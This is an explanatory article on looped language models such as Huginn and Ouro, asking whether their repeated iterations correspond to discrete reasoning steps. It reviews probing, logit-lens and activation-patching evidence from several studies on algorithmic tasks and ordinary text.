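# Do the iterations of looped language models correspond to reasoning steps?

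## What is a looped language model, and what would it mean for its iterations to be steps?

A looped language model applies one block of layers several times, with the same weights, to produce each token. Each pass through the block is an iteration. The design goes back to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues presented in 2019. It attracted little work until 2025, when two teams scaled it to billions of parameters. Looping gives a model more computation per token without making it larger. It also hides some of the computation from readers, because the model can work through a problem internally and write only the answer.

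Whether anyone can follow that internal work depends partly on how the model divides it among its iterations. If each iteration carried out one step of a calculation, a researcher with access to the model's internals could decode the steps in turn, but this would not recover the reasoning if the iterations do something else. The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

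### Layers, hidden states and shared weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and these vectors together make up the hidden state. Each layer then updates the hidden state. Attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small network processes each position separately. The layer's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how it transforms its input. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

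In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights and runs once per token. A looped model runs the same few layers repeatedly. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models of both kinds. The model that ran a block of four layers eight times had 3.22 million parameters, while the model with 32 separate layers had 25.72 million. Both have an effective depth of 32, which is the number of layers applied in a forward pass, counting repeats. A looped model's iteration budget is the number of iterations it trains or runs with.

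One line describes what happens in the loop:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t iterations, F is the repeated block, and e is the prompt after the model has encoded its tokens as vectors. F stays the same from one iteration to the next, but Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that it can still perform different operations at different iterations. Its input h(t) changes, and the block can respond differently to different inputs. Similarly, a processor's circuits are the same at every clock tick, but whether they add or multiply depends on the instruction they receive.

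### Huginn and Ouro

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, who compare eight looped models, observe that studies of individual iterations have mostly covered two open models, Huginn and Ouro. These two differ in almost every design choice.

Huginn, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers run once to encode the prompt. A core of four layers then runs as many times as the user chooses, and two final layers turn the resulting hidden state into a prediction. The hidden state starts as random noise. At every iteration, the model joins the current state to e, the encoded prompt, and feeds both into the core. This is called input re-injection. Geiping and colleagues compare it to gradient descent, which improves a guess through repeated corrections. Each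 correction has to use the data again, or the outcome would depend only on the starting guess. Their comparison describes one estimate that keeps improving rather than a chain of separate steps.

Huginn's training did not assign a fixed role to any iteration. For each small batch of text, the training code drew a random number of iterations, 32 on average, so the twentieth iteration was the last for some batches and a middle one for others. The loss depended only on the final prediction, and to save memory the code computed weight updates for the looped block from only the last eight iterations. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the block the number of the current iteration as an input, but dropped the idea because the resulting models were not useful when run for more iterations than in training.

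Ouro, the model in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has no separate opening and closing layers. It repeats its whole stack four times, with 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter version. The encoded prompt e is the starting state and does not enter again, so the update simplifies to h(t+1) = F(h(t)), with h(0) = e. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) treats whether the prompt is re-injected at each iteration as the main distinction between looped models. In its experiments, noise four times as large as the starting state reduced every model without re-injection to broken or unrelated text, while models that received the prompt again at each iteration largely withstood noise fifty times as large.

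Ouro's iterations were also trained differently. Its output layer predicts the next token at the end of every iteration, and all of these predictions count towards the loss. A learned exit gate estimates whether the model could stop at each iteration, which sets the weight of that iteration's prediction. Zhu and colleagues began with eight iterations, saw sudden jumps in the loss, and cut the number to four after 3 trillion of the eventual 7.7 trillion training tokens. The training loss rewards Ouro for predicting the right next token as early as the first iteration, but not for holding an intermediate result there.

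| | Huginn | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the repeated block | 4 | 24 | 48 |
| Layers that run once | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Iterations | variable; 32 on average in training | 4 | 4 |
| Effective depth | 132 at 32 iterations, 68 at 16 | 96 | 192 |
| Encoded prompt enters | at every iteration | at the start only | at the start only |
| Training loss applies to | the final prediction | every iteration | every iteration |

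*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compares these two with an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. That is close to Huginn's depth at 16 iterations and a third of the depth of the larger Ouro.

The number of layers in the looped block affects how plausible it is that each iteration is a single reasoning step. An iteration of Huginn runs four layers, while an iteration of Ouro-2.6B runs 48, as many as some complete language models have. Ouro could therefore finish a short calculation within its first iteration, so finding one step per iteration would be more surprising in Ouro than in Huginn.

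In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter version of Loopie, a newer design that runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. Its repeated block is a single layer, so the model never returns from the end of its stack to the beginning.

### Latent reasoning and written reasoning

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer. Asked for 2\*3+1, a model might write that 2\*3 is 6 and that 6+1 is 7. It appends each token to the text and reads it back when it predicts the next one. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation in hidden states that the model doesn't write out. A model that replies with only 7 has either recalled the answer or multiplied and added in its hidden states. Ordinary transformers can also reason latently, but their depth limits how much they can do, and looping raises that limit.

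A token can carry much less information than a hidden state. Huginn has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so the choice of one token conveys at most 16 bits, while its hidden state holds 5,280 numbers at every position. Geiping and colleagues consider it wasteful to force the results of heavy internal computation through a single token each time. They add that latent reasoning, which stays in the hidden state, needs no specially written demonstrations for training. They also hope it can pursue several directions at once and capture kinds of thought that are hard to put into words, such as spatial thinking. However, people can't monitor latent reasoning by reading it, as they can a written chain of thought. Olszowiec and colleagues note that even a written chain does not always match the computation behind the answer.

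A looped model can use both routes. The "Thinking" versions of Ouro write out their reasoning while each token passes through up to four iterations. Zhu and colleagues made these versions by training Ouro further on 8.3 million examples, mostly of mathematical reasoning and code.

Zhu and colleagues describe the hidden states of successive iterations as a latent chain of thought that progressively refines the model's representation. This description combines two different claims. In a chain, successive states hold different results, such as 6 and then 7, while in refinement they hold increasingly good estimates of the same thing. The hope of reading hidden reasoning iteration by iteration depends on the states forming a chain. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) prove that an iteration can simulate one step of a written chain of thought, but this doesn't show that training leads models to use iterations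 that way.

### Five ways to divide up a sum

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the sum 2\*3+1 in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* to explain what they looked for in Huginn. Its intermediate result is 6 and its final result is 7. Suppose a looped model with a budget of four iterations answers it correctly, and a researcher could read the hidden state perfectly after each iteration. The table shows five patterns the researcher might find, with entries invented for illustration.

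| Pattern | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | After iteration 3 | After iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step per iteration | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Constant number of steps per iteration (here two) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Steps in order, irregular pace | nothing yet | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Refinement of the whole answer | 5, 7 and 8 about equally likely | 7 slightly ahead | 7 well ahead | 7 almost certain |
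| No separable steps | many partial clues, mixed together | the same clues, mixed differently | the same again | 7 |

If each iteration performs one step, the first multiplies, the second adds, and the remaining two keep the answer unchanged. People usually have this pattern in mind when they call iterations "thoughts".

If the model performs a constant number of steps per iteration, such as two, it does both operations in the first pass. The 6 then appears only between layers inside the block, so someone who looks only at the ends of iterations will miss it. A sum this short cannot show that the pace is constant, but a chain of eight operations could. At two steps per iteration, the second, fourth, sixth and eighth results would appear at the ends of the four iterations. Both this pattern and the one-step pattern count as step alignment, a regular match between iterations and the successive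 steps of an algorithm.

The match is weaker if the steps occur in order but at an irregular pace. The 6 always comes before the 7, but it may appear after the second iteration on one prompt and after the first on another. A researcher could still recover the order of the reasoning but could not predict which iteration would contain a given step. Wu and colleagues observed all the patterns described so far in small looped models trained to follow a path through a graph. The models' readouts moved forward one node per iteration in some cases, two in others, and by uneven amounts when the model had six iterations for eight moves.

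In iterative refinement, the model makes a rough estimate of the whole answer in the first iteration and improves it in later ones, without ever computing 6 as a separate step. If stopped after one iteration, it would have a poor answer and no product, whereas a model that works in steps would have the correct product but no answer. If refinement continues long enough, the state may reach a fixed point, where further iterations no longer change it.

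In the last pattern, no iteration makes a contribution that we could name. The model might work out in parallel that the answer is odd, larger than 5 and close to twice 3, adding a little to each of these in every iteration and combining them only at the end. Every iteration matters to the result, but none of them performs the multiplication. Unlike in refinement, there may be no usable guess until the last iteration.

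Real models may well mix these patterns. A model could compute the 6 cleanly and then refine the 7 over several iterations, or refine the 6 over three iterations before adding anything. Lu and colleagues treat smooth refinement as strong evidence against a hidden chain of thought. This is reasonable when refinement runs from the first iteration to the last, but less so when it covers only the last few.

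### Three tools for reading a hidden state

Researchers rely mainly on linear probes, the logit lens and activation patching, each of which can mislead in a different way.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen variable from a hidden state. To look for the 6, a researcher would run the model on thousands of problems of the form a\*b+c, record the hidden state after each iteration, and label each state with the product a\*b. For each iteration, the researcher would train a classifier on most of the recorded states. If it predicts the product for problems it wasn't trained on, the state after that iteration contains the product in a form that can be read with a weighted sum of the state's numbers.

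High accuracy alone proves little, because a probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes again. A probe can succeed at the random version only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second was much better at learning random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

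Sesodia and colleagues use a simpler control for looped models. They shuffle the labels among the examples, train a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. They count an intermediate result as present once the difference reaches 0.5 on a scale from zero to one. This guards against memorising, but a flexible enough probe could still take the 2 and the 3 from the hidden state and do the multiplication itself, which is a good reason to keep probes linear.

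Even a sound positive result shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. In the models of Sesodia and colleagues, which follow arrows from one numbered node to the next, a probe could still detect a node about two iterations after the model had moved past it. A negative result is even weaker evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher looked. The 6 might be at another token position, or in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

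The logit lens applies a model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens the model favours, and it needs no training. After the first iteration on 2\*3+1, a one-step model would rank the token 6 first, while a refining model would favour several digits, including 7. The method is somewhat ill-suited to ordinary transformers, because their output layer never learned to interpret the middle layers. It suits looped models better because, as Olszowiec and colleagues point out, every iteration ends at the same place in the network as the final one. It suits Ouro best, because training applied the output layer at the end of every iteration. The readings are less accurate even slightly away from the end of an iteration. Wang and Reid found that the top token at the end of an early iteration matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time, compared with 71% a single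 layer before the end of the whole computation.

In Huginn, different lenses can give very different readings of the same state. The closing layers normally stand between the core and the output layer, so Lu and colleagues compared the logit lens with a "coda lens" that passes the state through those layers first. On an arithmetic question, at the output of the core's fourth layer, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. At the core's first layer, the logit lens returned digits and the coda lens returned "answer" and "clarification". Someone who tried only one lens at one layer could therefore have concluded either that the model was processing numbers or that it was not. A lens can also only express a state as tokens, whatever the layer, and a model need not store a product in the form in which it would write it.

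Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden state, not just whether the information is there. The researcher copies part of the hidden state from one run into another and lets the remaining iterations finish. Suppose the receiving run is computing 2\*3+1 and the donor run is computing 2\*4+5, which has product 8 and answer 13. After the first iteration, the researcher copies only the vector at the position where the answer will appear, so the other positions still hold the original sum. If the model then answers 9, the copied vector carried the product 8 and the later iterations added the receiver's 1, as we would expect if the iterations were steps. If it answers 13, the vector already carried the donor's answer or enough of the donor's problem to reach it. If it answers 7, the copied vector had no lasting effect.

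How much such a test can prove depends on the choice of donor. Sesodia and colleagues first used donors that shared the receiver's arrows and differed only in the starting node. In two of three trained models, patching after the second iteration or later always produced the donor's answer, and in the third model this held from the sixth iteration. They then used donors with different arrows, which is closer to the test with 2\*4+5. The result that combined the two paths appeared in only one of five models. The easier test shows that the state determines the answer. The harder one checks whether the state does so by holding an intermediate result that the next iteration continues from.

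A single patch with no effect is also poor evidence that the patched content did not matter. Wang and Reid found that each iteration of Ouro tends to rebuild content they had overwritten, so a change lasted only if they maintained it through all the remaining iterations.

Unlike the logit lens, probes and patching require researchers to know beforehand which intermediate result to label or which quantity should differ between donor and receiver. This is trivial for a sum, and Sesodia and colleagues chose their task because every hop has a known correct answer. They note that natural text comes with no such record of what the intermediate states should be.

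## When do iterations match steps on algorithmic tasks?

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that one iteration can simulate one step of written reasoning. For any ordinary transformer that writes m tokens of reasoning before its answer, some looped transformer produces the same output in m iterations. Algorithmic tasks are the easiest place to check whether trained models work this way, because researchers know the correct intermediate results.

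### What the proof leaves open

The proof constructs the looped model. The model's prompt ends with m blank tokens, one for each token the ordinary model would write. A counter in the hidden state tracks the current iteration, and the block uses it to avoid changing finished positions. In each iteration, the block computes the next token of the chain, and attention passes the result to the next position, where the block uses it in the following iteration.

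The block needs a few more layers than the ordinary model, some extra attention heads and a slightly wider hidden state. Each iteration therefore does as much work as a complete model does to write one token. Huginn's block has only four layers, so at one step per iteration the construction would let it imitate only the written reasoning of a transformer with fewer than four layers.

Training may not find these weights, because the loss rewards correct answers, which different algorithms can produce. Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped model can solve some sequential problems in far fewer iterations than there are steps. For example, finding the last digit of the sum of 32 digits takes 31 additions if the digits are added one after another. A looped model with a single layer can finish in five iterations if it adds neighbouring digits in pairs, then adds the pair totals, and so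 on until one total remains. A probe that looked for the running total after each digit would miss most of what this model computes.

Experiments by Saunshi and colleagues suggest that trained models can do more than one step per iteration. In one task, the model reads 256 letters, finds an earlier occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter that followed it, and repeats this for 32 hops. A one-layer block run for six iterations solved 99.5% of these problems, compared with 49% for the same layer run once. Six iterations can't cover 32 hops at one hop each. The researchers measured only accuracy on this task, so the experiment doesn't show how the model divided the hops among iterations.

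### Following a path through 16 nodes

Sesodia and colleagues did look inside their models. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, the arrows of a cycle through 16 numbered nodes, then gives a starting node and a number of hops, H. For example, four hops from node 3 might lead through nodes 11, 6 and 2 to the answer, 9. The loss depended only on the final layer's output, so training did not reward a model for representing node 11 at any particular point. Training started with single hops and worked up to 15.

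They trained their looped model (four layers, eight iterations) and its ordinary 32-layer counterpart with five random seeds each, which determined the initial weights and the training data. A run counted as solving the task if it was at least 80% accurate at every hop length from 1 to 15. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

| Learning rate | Looped model, runs that solved the task | 32 separate layers, runs that solved the task |
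|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary model can also learn the task, as the middle row shows, but only the looped model learns it at the highest rate. The advantage of looping here is therefore mostly that training succeeds over a wider range of settings. A harder version with 32 nodes gave weaker evidence of an advantage. On a 16-node cycle, 15 hops forward lead to the same place as one hop back, so no query needs more than eight steps. The larger cycle removes that shortcut for the hop lengths tested. On it, the ordinary model never got beyond one hop in three runs, while the looped model reached six hops in one run, one in another and none in the third.

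The looped and ordinary models reached their answers differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state after every layer. In one looped run on a four-hop query, the first node became readable at layer 8, the second at layer 11, the third at layer 15 and the answer at layer 16. In every looped run at this setting, the nodes that became readable did so in the right order. In an ordinary model trained at the middle learning rate, no node was readable until layer 26, and then all three nodes and the answer became readable within five layers.

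The number of hops per iteration depended on the iteration budget. On eight-hop queries:

- With 16 iterations of a two-layer block, two of the three accurate runs made about one hop per iteration and finished by iteration 12.
- With eight iterations of a four-layer block, the model needed about two iterations for the first hop and later made two hops in a single iteration, so it still finished on time.
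- With four iterations of an eight-layer block, it made several hops within single iterations and reached the answer in the last one.

The 16-iteration model had more iterations than these queries needed, but its training also included queries of up to 15 hops, which would take 15 iterations at one hop per iteration. On a 12-hop query, the probe reading for the twelfth node peaked at the final iteration. The model could have reached that node in four backward steps, but the nodes on that route were barely readable. It had learned to walk forwards, even when that took more steps.

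### The runs that do not fit

Patching gives only partial support for the idea that each iteration continues from where the last one stopped, because the copied state rarely worked in a prompt with a different cycle. In the best of five runs, the model continued from the copied node along the new arrows in at most 19% of answers, and the other four runs did no better than guessing among 16 nodes. One possible reason is that the state identifies a node partly by where its arrow appears in the prompt, which changes between prompts. Another is that the state already contains information about the rest of the walk.

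Some runs gave correct answers without readable steps. One 16-iteration model answered 99% of eight-hop queries correctly, although the probes never found hops 2 to 7. Under the logit lens, its probability was spread over several nodes until late and settled on the answer only after the last iteration. That looks more like refining a guess than moving from node to node. Even when the probes could read a run's steps, the logit lens showed the current node at successive iterations in only one run per iteration budget. In the others, it showed only the answer.

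The task had one correct node at every step, and the models had at most 26 million parameters. If models can answer correctly without a readable sequence under these conditions, a correct answer from a larger model is poor evidence that its iterations followed steps.

### How the iteration budget sets the pace

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the relationship between budget and pace more precisely. In their main task, the input is a sequence of rearrangements of four objects, drawn from the 24 possible. At each position, the model must name the single rearrangement equivalent to all those so far combined. The position gives the number of rearrangements to combine, so researchers can check how much of the sequence a model has solved after each iteration.

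In the models that learned the task, the solved part grew from the start of the sequence by a roughly constant number of positions per iteration. Zhang and colleagues call its edge the computation frontier. Its speed v followed a simple rule, which they call the budget law:

v ≈ n / T

Here n is the length of the training sequences and T is the number of iterations the model can use on each one during training. To finish a sequence of 32 positions, the model must solve one position per iteration when T is 32, two when T is 16, and four when T is 8. The measured speeds closely match these values.

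| Iterations allowed for a sequence of 32 | Speed needed to finish (positions per iteration) | Median measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 32 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.00 |

In each row, Zhang and colleagues kept the ratio of iterations to positions fixed for all lengths, so a model with 16 iterations for 32 positions had eight iterations for 16 positions. They also fitted a curve to 23 models at eight levels of demand, from the loosest budget to one eight times as tight. Speed rose in proportion to demand raised to the power 0.98 ± 0.04. An exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the demand doubles the speed.

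The law implies that "one step per iteration" describes a training schedule as much as a way of reasoning. A model with a tight schedule does several steps in each iteration, while one with a loose schedule may take two iterations to do a single step. Anyone who knows the schedule and the task could predict which iteration should contain a given result.

Zhang and colleagues took models that had learned to combine rearrangements from a set of 60 at one position per iteration, and continued training them with far fewer iterations. In all four attempts, the model kept its method and doubled its speed. Learning the method from scratch was much less reliable. Only 8 of 22 models trained that way on this larger set learned it, and the rest never got past the second position.

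The tight schedule in that experiment allowed about log₂ n + 3 iterations, or eight for a sequence of 32. This is enough for the pairing method that Saunshi and colleagues proved possible, but the models still worked along the sequence from the start. Models trained with this schedule on the 24 rearrangements advanced about two positions per iteration, too slowly to finish a sequence of 32 in eight iterations. Their accuracy at that length rose from 69% after eight iterations to 97% after 16, so running them for longer than in training let them complete more steps.

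Another test by Zhang and colleagues supports the view that the frontier is part of the computation rather than a by-product of the readout. When they replaced the state at one position after one iteration, the change harmed only later positions that the frontier had not yet passed. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved at the speed they had measured for the frontier. They also argue that common tests of looped models miss this kind of progress because the tests are applied to iterations after the computation is finished.

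The law has limits. On parity, where the model must say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, speed never fell below about 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, however many iterations were allowed. Each step takes so little computation that an iteration can easily handle more than one. With the set of 60 rearrangements, speed stopped at about 2.5 when the schedule required 4. The models with the logarithmic schedule, where the required speed varied with length, reached about 2 when the average required was 4. Zhang and colleagues therefore present the law as an empirical regularity, not as a theorem about what training must do.

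### Different paces under the same training

In graph-walk experiments by Wu and colleagues, models trained in the same way did not all work at the same pace, contrary to what the budget law would predict. They trained a two-layer block to follow a path through ten nodes, with eight iterations for walks of up to eight moves and a loss applied only to the final answer. They trained 12 models that differed only in their random seed and recorded the most frequent prediction after each iteration.

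In five of the 12 models, the predictions advanced one node per iteration. In two, they advanced two nodes per iteration, twice as fast as the budget required, and stayed on the answer after reaching it in about five iterations. In the other five, they advanced less regularly, with pauses or sudden jumps. These results may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because of the training signal. Their models had to answer at every position in the sequence, while these had to produce only one answer at the end of a walk, which leaves more freedom in how to reach it.

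The pace can also change within a single model. One model had only six iterations for eight moves, and its predictions advanced two nodes in each of the second and third iterations and one node in each of the last three. Wu and colleagues tested whether the hidden state entering the block determines how far the block advances the prediction.

They froze this model's block after training and let it run for six iterations on an eight-move question. They then applied a small linear map to the hidden state before a seventh iteration. The map adjusted the vector at each token separately, so it could not gather information about the graph by itself. They trained one version of the map to make the seventh iteration move one node beyond the answer and another to make it move two. The first succeeded on 99.6% of test cases, compared with 48.2% without a map, and the second succeeded on 98.2%.

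Copying attention patterns between one-node and two-node runs often switched the result. An attention pattern determines which earlier tokens a position reads from. On average over three models, putting the two-node pattern into a one-node run raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. In these models, much of the difference between a short step and a long one is in which tokens the block reads from. Wu and colleagues found a similar role for attention in Ouro.

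Control weakened with repeated use of the maps. Applying the one-node map twice in a row still gave the correct second node in 93.6% of cases, but accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third use. Mixing the two maps over eight further iterations reduced accuracy to about 10%, roughly chance among ten nodes. An iteration can therefore perform a recognisable step without leaving a state from which the next iteration can perform another.

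Training the block to move one node per iteration also made it better at one-node moves and worse at two-node moves. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models, with the same starting weights and data within each pair. One model in each pair had a loss only on the final answer, and the other also had a loss at every iteration for reaching the next node. After training, the maps steered the models with the per-iteration loss to a one-node move every time, but to a two-node move in only 13.2% of cases. For the models trained only on the final answer, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%.

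### Combining facts from memory

In all of these tasks, the prompt contains the information the model needs. But a question such as "who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires facts stored in the model's weights. The model must retrieve John Lennon, then use that to retrieve Yoko Ono. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) studied this kind of reasoning with invented entities and relations, so the models could not rely on anything they had learned elsewhere.

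In one experiment, models learned 40,000 single facts and practised combining pairs of them, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a combined question during training. Ordinary transformers with four and eight layers failed on questions that combined two of these facts. Models that ran a four-layer block two or more times learned to answer them. Kohli and colleagues attribute this to where facts are stored. An ordinary transformer tends to retrieve the first fact in its early layers and the second in its later ones, so a fact learned only in the early layers is not available for the second retrieval. A looped model runs the same layers again, so a fact it can use in the first iteration is also available in the second.

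The logit lens showed the intermediate entity becoming readable before the final one, as a step-by-step account predicts. This order emerged late in training. The models first memorised the training questions without reliably representing the intermediate entity, and needed about a hundred times as many passes through the data to learn to handle the uncombined facts.

Results on longer chains also show that an iteration need not match a step. Kohli and colleagues trained models on progressively longer chains and recorded the longest that each could learn. Models with seven and eight iterations both reached 16 hops, which requires at least two hops per iteration on average. Some models solved longer chains when run for more iterations at test time. The eight-iteration model, trained on chains of at most 16 hops, solved chains of up to 24. Models trained with four iterations or fewer gained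 nothing from the extra iterations.

Extra iterations eventually hurt performance. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the score of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival. In every model and at every chain length they examined, this margin rose with each iteration, peaked, and then fell, an effect they call overthinking. The effect was milder in models trained with a varying number of iterations, and feeding the input back in at each iteration did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues' models that reached 97% accuracy after 16 iterations fell to 78% after 48. In both cases the model cannot reliably detect that the last step is complete and keep its answer unchanged.

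High accuracy on long problems does not always mean that a model performed every step. In an early version of Kohli and colleagues' data, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to handle chains of 80, some with only four iterations. Activation patching on a 60-hop example showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations in the question. In that dataset, a short ending often nearly determined the final entity, so the models could skip most of the chain. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that each relation linked every entity to a different one.

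### Whether shared weights are enough

Some algorithmic tasks have no discrete steps. In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave a one-layer looped model pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear function and asked it to predict the output for a new input. Standard iterative methods solve this problem by repeatedly correcting an estimate, and the model's error likewise fell with each iteration until the model settled at a fixed point. Within limits, a smaller training budget made it settle sooner, much as a smaller budget made the frontier in Zhang and colleagues' work move faster. Because the budget can change the pace of both gradual refinement and discrete steps, its effect on pace does not show which of the two is happening.

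Ordered steps can also appear without looping. Sesodia and colleagues trained their ordinary 32-layer model with an additional loss at layers 8, 16 and 24. Two of five runs solved the task, and in those runs the intermediate nodes became readable in order, though at uneven intervals. The additional loss had much the same effect on separate layers as shared weights had on the looped model.

Sharing weights seems to make sequential methods easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues compared models with the same effective depth and number of parameters but different amounts of sharing. On the set of 60 rearrangements, models with one or two distinct groups of weights learned the task, and those with three or more failed. However, forcing a model to work in order did not help. When Zhang and colleagues revealed one input per iteration, the model learned parity but failed on the harder tasks, including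 one that models could learn when they saw the whole input from the start.

Whether iterations match steps on these tasks therefore depends on the problem, the training signal and the iteration budget, and the pattern can vary between random seeds even with the same training recipe. Knowing that a model applies the same weights repeatedly is not enough to predict how many steps an iteration will perform, or whether it will perform recognisable steps at all.

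## Which conditions of those tasks does ordinary text lack?

Sesodia and colleagues trained on a task that has a correct node at every step, and they included every hop length. Training on general text lacks both conditions. The researchers call the pattern of nodes becoming readable one after another a "staircase", and write of the two conditions that "we do not claim the staircase forms without them". They did not test removing either condition, so their results don't show whether the staircase would form in training on general text.

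Their task had three other conditions that ordinary text may lack: each step depended on the one before, the iteration budget was fixed, and the loss rewarded finishing the chain. The table compares their set-up with the one Kohli and colleagues used for chains of facts.

| Condition | Path through nodes (Sesodia and colleagues) | Chains of facts (Kohli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the last | Each hop starts at the node the last hop reached | Each fact starts from the entity the last fact supplied |
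| One correct value per step | One node | One entity |
| Chain lengths in training | 1 to 15 hops, in equal shares after a gradual build-up | 2 hops upwards, with a new length only after 95% accuracy on the one before |
| Iteration budget | Fixed for each model | Fixed for most models, sampled between 2 and 8 for one |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | Every token of the prompt, including the answers | Only the final entity |

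### A path and an unfinished sentence

In the path task on a cycle of 32 nodes, a question might ask for the node eight hops from node 3. The path might run through 11, 6, 2, 9, 14, 27 and 5 to the answer, 20. A model that follows the arrows one at a time can't reach 20 without first reaching 5, and nothing else in the prompt indicates that the answer is 20. A researcher knows which eight values to look for, and in what order.

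Suppose the model must choose the next word after "Because the bridge was closed, Maria took the". The grammar requires a noun or an adjective. "Maria took the" suggests a vehicle or a route, among other things. The closed bridge makes other ways of getting across more likely, and an earlier mention of a harbour would favour "ferry" in particular. Each clue can raise or lower the scores of candidate words without depending on the others. If grammar added 2 to the score of "ferry", the closed bridge 3 and the harbour 1, the total would be 6 in any order.

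The sentence "The bridge was closed, so Maria took the ferry" can be written as a chain: the bridge is closed, so Maria can't drive across, so she needs another crossing, so she takes the ferry. A model might compute something like this, but it doesn't have to, and a researcher would not know whether to look for "another crossing", "river" or nothing at all after the second iteration. The last step also has no single correct value. After "took the", the words "ferry", "tunnel" and "long" (as in "the long way round") are all reasonable, and the loss is lowest when the model gives each word the probability with which writers use it.

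### Chain lengths and budgets

Ordinary text contains chains of many lengths, but they aren't sorted by difficulty. Sesodia and colleagues trained on single hops for the first 7,000 of 100,000 steps and reached 15 hops only at step 30,000. Kohli and colleagues found that the early part of such a schedule can take most of the training. Their model with a sampled budget needed over 1.3 million updates before it could handle new four-hop chains, and then very few more to reach 19 hops. They conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the rule, and that extending it is then quick. A model trained on general text sees chains about constantly changing subjects and may never train on one rule for that long.

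The difference in budget is less clear, because Ouro's was fixed for most of its training. Huginn's was random, and Sesodia and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason other researchers found few signs of steps in it. But Kohli and colleagues' model with a sampled budget learned longer chains than any of their fixed-budget models. So random budgets don't prevent a looped model from learning to compose facts, although that result concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether a given hop happens at a given iteration.

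Using a fixed number of iterations may not align them with reasoning steps on ordinary text either. On the algorithmic tasks, that number determined how many steps the model completed per iteration, because each problem had a chain length to divide by it. Most tokens in ordinary text have no chain length, and Ouro runs the same four iterations for the last word of "in spite of" as for the result of a multiplication.

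### How much of the loss rewards a chain

Next-token training scores every token of a text. Measured in bits, the loss on a token is 3 if the model splits its probability equally among eight words, including the right one, and 0 if it gives the right word all the probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in fifty needs a serial chain and that the other 49 have a loss of 2 bits each, or 98 bits in total.

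If the model can't complete the chain and gives eight answers equal probability, its total loss on the fifty tokens is 101 bits. Learning to complete the chain would reduce that by 3 bits, or about 3%. If a shortcut has already narrowed the eight answers to two, the loss is 99 bits, and learning to complete the chain would reduce it by only 1 bit, or about 1%. A 5% improvement on the other 49 tokens would reduce the loss by 4.9 bits, more than learning to complete the chain would in either case.

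This argument is weaker than it looks, because answers made up a small share of the tokens in Sesodia and colleagues' training too. Each of their prompts had at most 200 tokens and contained five answers, about seven tokens in total. At that length, only about one scored token in thirty depended on the walk, yet the models learned it. Most of the remaining tokens listed arrows in random order, which a model can hardly learn to predict, so the walk was almost the only thing the models could get better at. In ordinary text the other 49 tokens depend on grammar, facts and style, and a model can keep improving at these for trillions of tokens. The chain's share of the loss that training can still reduce matters more than its share of the tokens, and it is probably much smaller for text than for the path task.

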